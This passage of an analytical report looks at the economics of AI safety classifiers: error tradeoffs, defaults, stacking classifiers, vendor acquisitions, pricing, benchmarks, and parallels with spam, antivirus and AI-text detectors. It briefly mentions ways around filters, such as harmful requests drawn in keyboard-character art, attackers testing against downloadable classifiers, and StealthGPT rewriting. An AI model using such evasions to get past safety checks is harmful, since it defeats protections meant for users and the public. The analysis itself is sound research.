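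Kumar's argument applies almost unchanged to these two vendors. Showing that real vendors specialise in this way would require comparing their classifiers' whole curves, because classifiers with very different published error rates may have the same curve.

### Defaults and what lies behind them

Lakera's default level is L4, which it calls "Paranoid". Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera's default policy, so the high false-positive rate they found probably reflects that setting. A lower level would reduce false positives but could not make Lakera match Qwen3Guard on plain requests, because Lakera's misses are already twice as common as Qwen3Guard's and would increase.

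Lakera doesn't expect all its customers to keep the default. It advises new customers to start by recording flags without blocking anything, then block leniently, and then tune the settings. Some customers may use the default without meaning to. Lakera warns companies that host the product themselves that it may report the default policy if it hasn't loaded their policy file. How much the default matters depends on how many customers keep it, and vendors could count them but have little reason to publish the number.

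If only some customers adjust their settings, two vendors with the same curve can still earn money from customers who keep the defaults by choosing different ones. The customers who adjust would increase price competition, since all of them would switch vendors for a tiny discount.

Keeping the default can be sensible because testing an alternative requires labeling many requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, a customer has to label about 10,000 to find 100 harmful ones. If the classifier misses five of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, a range too wide to tell the two vendors in the running example apart.

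For false positives, Lakera provides a simulator that shows how much of a customer's past traffic each level would have flagged, but someone would have to read the flags that a lower level would remove to learn which were correct. Customers who adjust their settings in response to complaints will tend to accept more misses, because misses rarely produce complaints.

The same threshold also doesn't mean the same thing in every classifier. In a well-calibrated classifier, 70% of the items that score 0.7 are harmful, but many classifiers are poorly calibrated. A customer who switches vendors or installs an update may therefore get a different balance of errors without changing the threshold.

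Training data also shifts the balance. Calvi and colleagues measured versions of Shieldstral trained on different data. The false-positive rates below are approximate, derived from their reported precision, detection rate and accuracy.

| Version, before any change of threshold | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | about 8% | 54% |
| Trained on public data and machine-written examples | about 50% | 5% |
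| Mixture of both versions and a general assistant | about 13% | 14% |

The extra examples turned a low-alarm classifier into a low-miss one. Mistral then combined the two versions instead of selling one of them. It averaged their internal parameters, with a small contribution from a general assistant, and got a classifier with low rates of both errors. The last two rows probably look better than they should, because the test items came from the same language models as the machine-written training examples.

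Adjusting the threshold can't fix a gap in what the classifier recognises. Sandoval and Topcu tested a rule that an assistant must not even agree to help with a harmful request. Two of their three classifiers had never learned this rule, and on one collection they detected violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of rules they had learned. The correction layer removed most of that difference.

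A setting that works well can stop working as traffic changes, and a customer who never rechecks their threshold would have no warning. Sandoval and Topcu gradually added ten unfamiliar kinds of harm to a classifier's traffic, one at a time. Their monitor typically raised an alarm once the new material reached 11.5% of traffic. In 79 of 100 trials, they restored the earlier performance with a limited number of new labels.

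### Verified access for security work

Some AI companies relax their filters for security workers whose identity they have checked. Anthropic offers such an exemption, which the engineer in ./techtipsy's account chose not to request.

Checking identity helps because the same request is more likely to be malicious when it comes from some people than from others. Suppose attackers are 20 times as likely as defenders to send a certain request about malware. If 5% of unverified senders are attackers, the request comes from an attacker 51% of the time. If only 0.1% of verified senders are attackers, it comes from an attacker 2% of the time. A company could reasonably block the first group and help the second, even though the classifier receives the same text from both.

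A check works better than the unsupported claims of permission in Campbell and colleagues' study because it is harder to fake. However, an attacker may still steal a verified account.

These programmes take away some of the customers most likely to choose a low-alarm vendor, because security teams have less reason to switch if their current supplier will relax its filter for them. But the supplier decides who qualifies, and a team that applies during an attack may not be able to wait several days for a decision.

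### Using two classifiers together

A customer can also change the balance by buying from both vendors. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar choice between two ways of approving projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two evaluators both approve it. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone. If each evaluator independently approves a share *p* of some type of project, the shares that go ahead are

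$$\text{hierarchy: } p^2 \qquad\qquad \text{polyarchy: } 1-(1-p)^2$$

The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. The better arrangement depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

For a classifier, letting a request pass amounts to approving it. Blocking a request when either classifier flags it is therefore a hierarchy, also called screening in series, and blocking only when both flag it is a polyarchy, or screening in parallel. With the two vendors from the running example and independent errors, the results are:

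| Rule | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-miss vendor alone | 30% | 5% |
| Low-alarm vendor alone | 20% | 10% |
| Block only when both flag | 20% × 30% = 6% | 1 − 95% × 90% = 14.5% |
| Block when either flags | 1 − 70% × 80% = 44% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |

If the second classifier were free and customers were spread evenly over α, 72% would block content only when both classifiers flag it, 24% would block it when either does, and 4% would use the low-miss vendor alone. At the prices in Kumar's model, about 40% would still buy both products, all of them customers who care mainly about false positives. The two products would then complement each other as well as compete.

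Requiring both classifiers to flag an input changes which improvements are worth paying for. A cut of two percentage points in the low-miss vendor's FN rate lowers the pair's FN rate by 1.8 points. The same cut in its FP rate lowers the pair's FP rate by only 0.4 points, because the other classifier already filters out most of the false alarms. The customer therefore gains more from the cut in misses unless it cares more than 4.5 times as much about the FP rate as about the FN rate.

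Requiring both flags also takes less computation. In the earlier example with 100,000 requests, a classifier flagged 2,930, and a second one would have to check only those. To catch what the first one missed, it would have to check the other 97,070. Alice's Vector uses the less demanding method, with a second stage that can overturn doubtful flags. Kohan points out that the second stage never receives what the first one misses. Vector also offers a keyword filter for particular names or terms, which works alongside the classifier and can catch some of those misses.

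All these gains shrink when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If their errors overlap completely, the low-miss vendor also flags every harmless request that the low-alarm vendor flags, and the low-alarm vendor also misses every harmful request that the low-miss vendor misses. Blocking only when both flag a request then gives a 20% FP rate and a 10% FN rate, the same as using the low-alarm vendor alone. Blocking when either flags it gives 30% and 5%, the same as using the low-miss vendor alone.

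Real classifiers make many of the same errors. In Waibl and colleagues' results, Qwen3Guard missed 56 of 1,100 harmful requests and IBM's Granite Guardian missed 76. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about four of the same requests, but both missed 47. Blocking a request when either classifier flags it would therefore lower the miss rate from Qwen3Guard's 5.1% to 4.3%, rather than to the 0.4% expected with independent errors.

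The two classifiers mostly fail on the same individual requests, and differences in difficulty between categories don't fully explain the overlap. If their errors were independent within each category, they would share about seven misses. The overlap may also arise because vendors train on similar public data or because some requests are hard for any classifier to judge.

Some disguises also work against nearly every system. When Waibl and colleagues drew harmful requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of 19 systems detected fewer than half of them. The other two also flagged most harmless requests drawn the same way.

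Combining two classifiers helps more when they miss different kinds of harmful content. Microsoft's classifier misses far more plain harmful requests than GPT-5.2 but does well on hate speech and self-harm, where GPT-5.2 is weakest. Blocking whatever either one flags would lower the miss rate from GPT-5.2's 10.5% to about 3% if their errors were independent within each category, or to 6% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The FP rate would be at most 2%. Adding the much weaker Microsoft classifier would therefore help GPT-5.2 more than adding Granite Guardian helps Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard alone already misses only 5.1%.

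## How do vendors actually compete and charge?

In Kumar's model, vendors specialise because a larger lead on one type of error lets them charge more. Real vendors have little room to raise prices this way. Several capable classifiers are free, cloud providers charge a fraction of a cent per request, and security companies increasingly sell classifiers as part of a larger product. Vendors mostly advertise speed, coverage and how well their classifier works with a customer's other software. Customers can rarely check the error rates.

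### Who supplies classifiers

On 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 tools that block unsafe output and attacks on AI systems. Five are open source or have an open-source edition. Of the other 12, six come from large cloud and network companies (Akamai, Amazon, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Google and Microsoft), four from start-ups that the directory marks as acquired or as having a parent company, and two from independent specialists, Lasso Security and NeuralTrust. The list leans toward security products and omits some specialists and many free classifiers.

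Security companies bought most of the early specialists. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. F5 (2025), which sells systems for managing and protecting network traffic, closed its purchase of CalypsoAI that September, having earlier put the price at $180 million. Check Point completed its purchase of Lakera in the last quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash, well below the $300 million estimated in Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*. The same article lists three similar deals, including SentinelOne's purchase of Prompt Security.

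The buying continued in 2026. In August, Fortinet bought Virtue AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026), and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In September, Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, announced that it would buy Guardrails AI. In November, CrowdStrike announced plans to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). Fiddler, whose models filter prompts and outputs, accounts for about four fifths of that sum.

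Investors still back some independent firms. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*), and Lasso announced a $30 million round the same month.

Alibaba, IBM, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all offer classifiers that anyone can download. These companies earn their money from products such as chips, cloud services, advertising and access to their main models, so they don't need to charge for classifiers. Developers can still stop maintaining free software. Protect AI's LLM Guard lost its maintainers in July 2026, a year after Palo Alto Networks bought the company.

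Anthropic keeps its classifiers for its own models, so customers can get them only by choosing Claude. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's new safety tools* that Claude's reputation for stronger safety controls helped Anthropic win business customers. Some people suspected that OpenAI released its free gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers partly to reduce that advantage. In this competition, the classifier helps sell a language model, and its cost is hidden in the model's price.

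### What they charge

In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80%, from $0.75 to $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) also announced an 85% cut, from $1.00 to $0.15, for its filter on topics that a customer wants to exclude. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed $0.15 for content filters in May 2026, although AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 on its European site.

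Google charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, the first two million tokens a month are free and each further million costs $0.10. The table shows the estimated monthly cost of a million requests, each 1,000 characters long, or about 250 tokens. The last three rows use the costs Waibl and colleagues measured on their own test items, whose lengths differ, so the comparison is rough.

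| Option | Price or measured cost | A million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $150 |
| Google's Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million | $25 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, run by the customer, one request at a time | $0.129 per 1,000 requests | $129 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, run by the customer in batches | $0.004 per 1,000 requests | $4 |
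| GPT-5.2 as judge, checking answers | $0.95 per 1,000 answers | $950 |

The $4 figure holds only if the customer can keep the hardware busy. Waibl and colleagues' cost and speed figures for Qwen3Guard imply that the processor rents for about $2.40 an hour, or roughly $1,800 for a month of continuous use. A customer who needs the classifier at all hours would pay less than AWS charges only above about 12 million requests a month. For a small firm, the cheapest option may therefore be a cloud provider's filter rather than a model that is free to download.

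Some vendors charge far more than AWS. Superagent, a smaller security vendor, sells 500 credits a month for $499 and charges one credit for each item its guardrails check. That is about a dollar per item, or more than 6,000 times AWS's price. The credits also pay for code scans, so customers probably don't buy them to filter ordinary chat traffic. Companies that sell through negotiated contracts often publish no price.

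The cloud prices look too low to reflect a valuable lead on one type of error. In Kumar's model, each vendor's price is a weighted average of the two gaps between the vendors' error rates. If a false positive cost a customer ten cents in wasted time, a vendor with a false positive rate one percentage point below its rival's would save the customer about $1 per 1,000 requests, more than six times AWS's entire price.

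Prices this low are closer to what Bertrand predicted for interchangeable products. They could also result from the fall in computing costs, or from cloud providers accepting a thin margin on the filter to keep customers who spend much more on their models.

### Competing with a free classifier

Suppose the two vendors in the running example face a free classifier with an FP rate of 0.20 and an FN rate of 0.05. The free classifier matches each vendor on the error rate where that vendor beats its rival, and has a lower rate of the other error, so neither vendor can sell at a positive price.

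The two vendors keep some customers if the free classifier is weaker. If it is halfway between them, with error rates of 0.25 and 0.075, half of all customers use it. The low-miss vendor does best by charging 0.0125 and serves 17% of customers, while the low-alarm vendor charges 0.025 and serves 33%. Their revenues are 93% and 82% lower, respectively, than in the main model. The table shows how cutting one error rate by 0.02 changes their remaining revenue.

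| Change | Main model | With the halfway free classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Low-miss vendor cuts misses | +27% | +156% |
| Low-miss vendor cuts false positives | −7% | +36% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts false positives | +19% | +55% |
| Low-alarm vendor cuts misses | −2% | +36% |

Each vendor still gains most by reducing the error on which it already beats its rival, but it no longer loses by reducing the other one. In the main model, that loss came from the rival's price cut, and the price of a free classifier can't be cut. The percentages are large only because the vendors now earn so little. Cutting misses adds 0.0032 to the low-miss vendor's revenue, compared with 0.0080 in the main model, so a vendor that has to pay for its research may not invest in reducing either error.

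The effect depends on the task. Qwen3Guard has low rates of both false positives and false negatives on plain requests, which comes close to the first case. Free purpose-built detectors did much worse on disguised requests, so a paid vendor could still offer something better there.

Attackers can download free classifiers too. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told Nolan that open release makes it easier to develop ways around a classifier. Attackers can practise on their own machines until a request passes, so a free classifier's FN rate may be higher against them than in a published test. A paid vendor that keeps its model private has some protection, but attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, but that free classifiers are still useful against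 everyone else.

### Classifiers inside larger contracts

A customer whose larger contract already includes a classifier pays nothing extra to use it, so a separate vendor has to compete with it much as it would with a free download. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that F5 planned to add CalypsoAI's software to its existing suite. Prompt Security is now part of SentinelOne's platform. Since October 2026, Fortinet has also offered its guardrails to customers of its network firewalls. Google sells Model Armor either separately or with its Security Command Center, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

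The security companies' main aim is to sell their products together. When Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, its announcement quoted a partner who praised the convenience of "a single vendor". CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings* reported that the company's chief executive later credited its growth to its platform strategy. Check Point (2025) likewise presented its purchase of Lakera as a way to offer a complete set of AI security products.

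A company that sells a bundle earns more from a better classifier only if the classifier affects who buys the bundle. F5 expected its purchase of CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue. Customers who choose a bundle for its firewalls are like those in the earlier example with two cloud platforms, where vendors had no incentive to specialise.

Bundling could also lead vendors to neglect both false positives and false negatives, because a customer who gets a mediocre classifier with its firewalls may never compare it with another. Cloudflare is a partial exception because it sells detection as a paid add-on to its largest customers, who can decline it.

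### What vendors advertise instead

None of Agent Security Index's short descriptions of the 17 tools gives a false-positive or false-negative rate. They mostly list which threats a tool covers and where it can be installed. The only performance figure is Lasso's claim that its newest engine decides in under five milliseconds on ordinary processors.

Other vendors also advertise speed. Fiddler claims that its models add less than 80 milliseconds to a request. Waibl and colleagues' measurements support the claim that purpose-built classifiers are faster than general models used as judges. On plain requests and answers, the typical purpose-built system was about five times as fast, but that comparison included locally run classifiers, whose timings leave out network delay. Among systems reached over the internet, it was about three times as fast.

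Speed and cost can outweigh a difference in how many harmful items a classifier misses. Waibl and colleagues compare a classifier that detects 95% of harmful items, but costs a dollar and takes three seconds per request, with one that detects 90% for a tenth of a cent in 100 milliseconds. If 1% of a million requests are harmful, the first classifier catches 500 more of them and costs $999,000 more. The customer would pay about $2,000 for each additional harmful request caught, and every end user would wait an extra 2.9 seconds per request.

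AWS also competes on language coverage. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a new tier that supports up to 60 languages and handles misspelled text better. For a customer with end users in many countries, better language coverage can reduce both false positives and false negatives, and it may matter more than a small difference in error rates on English text.

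Vendors' products now cover much more than harmful requests. Google's also looks for leaked personal data and malicious links, and Lakera's checks the tools a software agent uses. Dreadnode runs simulated attacks against agents, and CrowdStrike has added a switch that lets administrators shut down a misbehaving agent. Vendors also try to make their products work with as many systems as possible. AWS's filter, for example, can check models from OpenAI and Google.

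Paid vendors can compete with free classifiers by charging for additional features. F5 offers guardrails tailored to each customer, records for auditors, templates for particular regulations, and explanations of why the system accepted or blocked a request. A bank might pay for these features even if a free classifier made fewer errors.

Customised detection could also reduce the errors that matter to one customer, such as missed leaks of its trade secrets, which a general classifier would not recognise. A vendor with unusual data has a similar advantage. Citi Ventures' *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition* (2025) names Lakera's proprietary training data as what set it apart, though Citi Ventures had invested in the company.

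Data of this kind could lead vendors to specialise for a reason outside Kumar's model. A vendor with a large private collection of attacks can train its classifier to miss fewer attacks, but the collection would do little to help the classifier recognise harmless requests.

### Who measures the errors

Kumar assumes that customers know both vendors' error rates before they buy, but real customers have to rely on a small number of tests, many of them written by companies with products to sell. Guardrails AI's index is one example. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) is another. It compares a newer type of model with guardrails from Red Hat, which also published the paper. Agent Security Index still marks its laboratory tests of all 17 tools as pending.

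Goehausen and Sousa (2026) complain in *GATE AI* that published tests of attack detectors often leave out the threshold or choose a different one for each dataset. Either practice can make a detector look better than it would be in use, when a customer has to apply one threshold to everything. Their own test covers 12,111 items from 16 public collections, and its main results use a single threshold that keeps the FP rate at or below 1%. When they compare their detector with a rival, they adjust their detector's threshold so that its FP rate matches the rival's published rate.

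Goehausen and Sousa's test is better than the practice they criticise, but it has weaknesses. They acknowledge that matching thresholds on the test data slightly inflates their detector's results. They also had to assume a 1% false-positive rate for Lakera on three sets of attacks because Lakera had published none. Their detector was trained on other items from the same 16 collections, an advantage its rivals may not have had.

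The headline scores are also easy to misread. About 73% of the items are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 84. The tested detector's score of nearly 99 is much better, but a customer who assumed that a useless detector would score zero would greatly overestimate the gap.

In independent work supported by a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute, Waibl and colleagues reported false positives, false negatives, speed and cost. Such tests go out of date as products change. AWS, for example, updates its filter automatically, so the filter may behave differently a few months after a customer tests it, even if its name and price stay the same. AWS advises customers to keep checking that the filter meets their requirements.

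### When customers cannot check quality

In economics, a credence good is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies the idea to AI services in general. Its model has two providers at opposite ends of Hotelling's street, where distance stands for habits, existing software and the trouble of switching.

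Each provider chooses between a basic model and a reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, but it costs more to develop and run, and it is slower. All customers can see price and speed. Only some understand the evidence of reliability, although a provider can increase their number by paying for certification. If λ is the share who understand, *v* the value of greater reliability and *ℓ* the cost of slowness, then customers on average see an advantage of

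$$\lambda v - \ell$$

Everyone who uses the reliable model gets *v*, whether they expected it or not.

Providers may not develop a more reliable model even when customers would benefit from it. Suppose each customer gains 1 from greater reliability and loses 0.2 from slowness, and the reliable model costs an extra 0.1 to run. A customer also loses 1 by using the provider at the far end of the street. If 30% of customers understand the evidence and certification is unavailable, customers see an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which only covers the extra running cost. A provider that switched to the reliable model would still have half the market and the same profit per customer, so it would spend nothing on developing one.

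Yet half of all customers would each gain 0.7 from a reliable model after running costs. That averages 0.35 per customer across the whole market, so the model would be worth building at any development cost below that. Zhang and colleagues call this situation a quality trap. If 60% of customers understood the evidence, a provider would spend up to 0.105 per customer, still less than a third of what the model is worth.

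Certification helps only as far as customers can understand it. A minimum standard would force both providers to offer the reliable model. That makes sense where nearly every use is risky, but it would remove cheap, fast products that suit casual uses. Making providers liable for harm works even if customers understand nothing, because an unreliable model then costs its provider money.

The model fits the classifier market in one respect, because vendors advertise speed and coverage, which customers can check in an afternoon, and say much less about errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that more competition can make companies compete harder on whatever customers can see. They also note that an AI system's buyer, its users and the people its errors harm are often different.

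Their model has only one kind of reliability, so it can't predict which error vendors would neglect. Kumar's formulas can predict this if customers see one error more clearly than the other. Customers who notice only half of a difference in misses behave exactly like the customers described earlier who ignored half of the harm from misses, so the low-miss vendor again loses more than half of its gain from reducing misses.

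### Which error is harder to notice

False positives are easier to notice than false negatives. When a classifier wrongly blocks a request, the end user sees a refusal and may complain, and the system records the block. Products like F5's also explain it. Goehausen and Sousa set their false positive limit at 1% because operators report that people start to ignore a detector or work around it above roughly that rate. A false negative looks like any other request that passed, and the harm may come months later to someone the customer has never heard of.

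In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, a customer who read 200 randomly chosen flagged requests would find about 135 false positives. If the customer instead read 200 randomly chosen requests that had passed, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one false negative.

Wrong refusals, however, can be harder to notice than misses. Many people who get one leave, and others blame the language model. Somebody has to read the blocked requests to find out which blocks were wrong, and privacy rules may prevent that. A chatbot's offensive answer can be in the news within hours, but newspapers seldom report that a nurse got no answer to a question about doses.

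False negatives can also be easier to measure before a purchase. A customer can send a few hundred known harmful requests to each classifier and count how many pass, and companies such as Dreadnode sell simulated attacks. Measuring false positives properly requires a sample of the customer's own harmless traffic, which a new product doesn't have yet. A customer who relies on pre-purchase tests might choose a classifier that catches nearly everything and discover the false positives only after launch.

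Once a classifier is running, misses are harder to notice than false positives in most products. False positives keep producing evidence, even if much of it goes unread, while a customer learns of misses only by searching for them or when one causes visible harm. The exceptions are products with public output, such as an image generator on a social network, where outsiders search for misses. In an internal assistant or a private chatbot, a vendor that halved its misses might struggle to convince existing customers that anything had changed.

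## Did vendors of spam, malware and AI-text detectors specialise?

Vendors in these three markets mostly did not specialise. The leading spam filters and antivirus products have low rates of both false alarms and misses, and few rivals make up for more misses with fewer false alarms. Two AI-text detectors do differ as Kumar's model describes, one having fewer false alarms and the other fewer misses, but a third outperforms both and costs less. Public tests may help explain this, because the best-known ones give top awards only to products that do well on both errors.

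### Spam filters

Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security software, runs several rounds of spam-filter tests a year. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe a round in May 2026 in which 11 products received about 97,800 spam emails, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. With both rates in percent, each product's score is

$$\text{score} = \text{detection rate} - 5 \times \text{FP rate}$$

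Blocked newsletters count a fifth as much as other blocked emails. A product that delivers mail promptly earns an award if it scores at least 98. A higher award requires a detection rate of at least 99.5%, no blocked legitimate emails and almost no blocked newsletters.

In this round, one blocked legitimate email lowered a product's score by 0.42 points, as much as about 410 missed spam emails. A filter would therefore fail to earn the award if it blocked five of the 1,177 legitimate emails, even if it caught all the spam, or if it missed more than 2% of the spam, even if it blocked no legitimate email. The award thus excludes filters that specialise strongly in either catching spam or letting legitimate email through.

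The table gives selected results from this round and the two before it, which come from Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) and the March 2026 review. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Product | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 0% / 0.01% | 0% / 0.02% | 0% / 0.02% |
| SEPPmail | 0% / under 0.01% | 0% / 0.02% | 0% / 0.02% |
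| Fortinet | 0% / 0.08% | 0% / 0.11% | 0% / 0.05% |
| Zoho | 0.09% / 0.9% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0.6% |
| Coro | 0.38% / 0.2% | 0% / 7.2% | 0% / 0.1% |
| Rspamd Premium | 0.57% / 1.2% | 0.47% / 1.5% | 0.17% / 7.0% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 0.28% / 20.8% | 0.47% / 24.8% | 3.31% / 32.0% |

In June, eight of the 11 products blocked no legitimate email and missed about 0.1% of spam or less. Across the three rounds, in only five of 155 pairs of products did one product block less legitimate email while the other missed less spam. All five pairs include Coro or Rspamd Premium, and in some of them the difference depends on a handful of emails.

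The leaders' positions stayed the same from round to round, but Coro's changed. In December it narrowly missed the award because it blocked four legitimate emails. In March it blocked none but missed 7% of spam, including nearly half the spam from one of the test's three sources. By June it had low rates of both errors. Coro may have loosened its filter too far and then corrected it, although Virus Bulletin doesn't report what changed.

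Some products in earlier rounds were stronger on one type of error than the other. Kaspersky raised very few false alarms but failed one round because it let through too much spam, according to iTnews' *All but one pass Virus Bulletin spam test*. MessageStream and modusGate each caught more than 99% of spam but failed another round, apparently because of false positives, as iTnews' *Anti-spam vendors sail through Virus Bulletin tests* reported. By September 2017, Virus Bulletin (2017) was giving two Kaspersky products its higher award, and only three products in that round had any false positives.

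Bitdefender reduced both false positives and false negatives over time instead of specialising. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) reported that its spam filter had a false positive rate of 0.6% and a false negative rate of 1.9%, and that both had fallen slightly after its developers worked on the filter.

Some of the apparent progress comes from smaller samples of legitimate email. The March 2012 round had about 9,000 legitimate emails, going by the totals in Virus Bulletin (2012). A filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate email in 1,000 would almost certainly block at least one of 9,000, but it has about a 31% chance of blocking none of 1,177. The leaders could therefore still differ in their true FP rates. Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* points out that many vendors advertise a rate of one in 250,000 or better, and that checking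 such a rate would take at least 750,000 legitimate emails.

The published results also omit about half of the products tested in June, because their vendors chose to keep the results private. A vendor with lopsided error rates would have had more reason than most to make that choice.

### Antivirus software

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests whether antivirus software stops malicious files before they change a computer. In March 2026 it ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files and a set of harmless ones. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) reports false alarms as a count, not a rate.

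The laboratory sorts products into four groups by how much malware they stop, then lowers the grades of those with more than ten false alarms. A product in the best group gets the top grade with up to ten false alarms, the second grade with 11 to 20, the third with 21 to 40, and the lowest with more than 40. A product in the worst group gets the lowest grade even if it raises no false alarms.

The table compares selected products with their results six months earlier, from AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025), which used 9,995 malicious files.

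| Product | Missed, September 2025 | False alarms | Missed, March 2026 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Norton | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| ESET | 0 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| F-Secure | 1 | 45 | 2 | 19 |
| McAfee | 0 | 46 | 3 | 14 |
| Trend Micro | 48 | 6 | 91 | 8 |
| Panda | 15 | 85 | 83 | 54 |

There is more sign of specialisation among anti-malware products than among spam filters. Trend Micro raised few false alarms but missed far more malware than most products in both rounds. McAfee missed no malware in September but raised 46 false alarms. On accuracy alone, however, customers had little reason to choose either. Kaspersky made fewer errors of both kinds than Trend Micro in both rounds, and ESET also missed nothing in September, with only ten false alarms.

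Half of the products in the March test run on three detection engines, because companies license them to each other. Counting one product per engine (F-Secure for the engine it licenses from Avira) leaves 13 products and 78 pairs. In 45 of these pairs, one product is better on both types of error, and in 24 each product is better on one. Most of those 24 splits come from small differences. Only four differ by ten or more on both error counts, and all four include Trend Micro.

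Kaspersky and Bitdefender combined strong protection with few false alarms in both rounds, while Panda raised the most false alarms in both. In AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2025* (2025), Kaspersky also won gold for malware protection and for few false positives, and Bitdefender won bronze for both. The laboratory gives these awards separately, so a specialised vendor could have won one without the other.

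McAfee, F-Secure and Microsoft moved away from the low-miss end between September and March, each raising far fewer false alarms and missing slightly more malware. McAfee and F-Secure had a clear reason to change, since false alarms had earned them the lowest grade in September. But the shift can't be attributed to the awards alone, because the average number of false alarms across all products also fell, from 23 to 14, and the laboratory had changed how it assembled the malicious files, leaving out some that every product detected.

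Free products compete well in this market. Avast's free product and the Microsoft product that comes with Windows both earned the top grade in March. AV-Comparatives notes that some free programs protect as well as paid ones but may offer less technical support and fewer features. Antivirus vendors, like safety-classifier vendors, may find it easier to charge for support and features than for a better error rate.

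### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A false positive can mean accusing an honest student of cheating, and a false negative lets machine-written work pass as a person's. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the RoBERTa model.

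The two University of Chicago researchers collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four language models write passages of similar length on the same topics. Each detector gives a passage a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the error rates when a score of at least 0.5 counts as machine-written, with the FN rate averaged over the four models.

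| Detector | FP rate | FN rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 18.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.1% |

At this threshold, OriginalityAI produces fewer false positives and GPTZero misses fewer AI texts. Jabarian and Imas's summary recommends GPTZero to users who want few false positives, but in their results OriginalityAI has the lower false positive rate at every fixed threshold they tried. Pangram has no more false positives than OriginalityAI and a tenth of the misses, so a detector can keep one type of error low without making as many of the other as these two products do.

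Thresholds aren't comparable between detectors, so Jabarian and Imas also compared the products under a "policy cap", the highest FP rate that an institution such as a school will accept. They adjusted each detector's threshold to keep its FP rate at or near the cap, then compared how much machine-written text each one missed. The averages below come from their results for the four models.

| Cap on FP rate | Pangram misses | GPTZero misses | OriginalityAI misses |
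|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 100% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

GPTZero's and OriginalityAI's error curves cross twice. OriginalityAI is the better choice for a customer who caps the false positive rate at 0.5%, GPTZero is better at 1%, and OriginalityAI is better again at 5%. The two products are therefore horizontally differentiated, and customers can't remove the difference by moving a threshold.

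GPTZero fails at the strictest cap because changing its threshold barely changes its false positive rate. The rate is 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so some human passages evidently score close to 1. GPTZero can therefore keep false positives below 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

Customers who care only about accuracy and price should still choose Pangram at every cap in the table. It costs about 2.3 cents per passage on average, compared with 4.1 for OriginalityAI and 5.7 for GPTZero. In Kumar's model, a vendor that is better on both errors charges more than its rival. Pangram charges less, so customers must be staying with the other two for reasons other than current accuracy, such as habit, other features or not knowing the error rates.

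The detectors' positions also depend on whether writers try to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas put the machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to look human-written. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the kind of text and the model that wrote it, while Pangram never missed more than 5%. So although GPTZero has a low miss rate on ordinary machine-written text, it gives little protection against a student who uses such a tool.

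The study covers a single round, so it can't show whether the vendors are diverging. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, so the results under each cap are somewhat better than a customer should expect. They expect the ranking to change as detectors, language models and rewriting tools improve, and recommend regular public audits.

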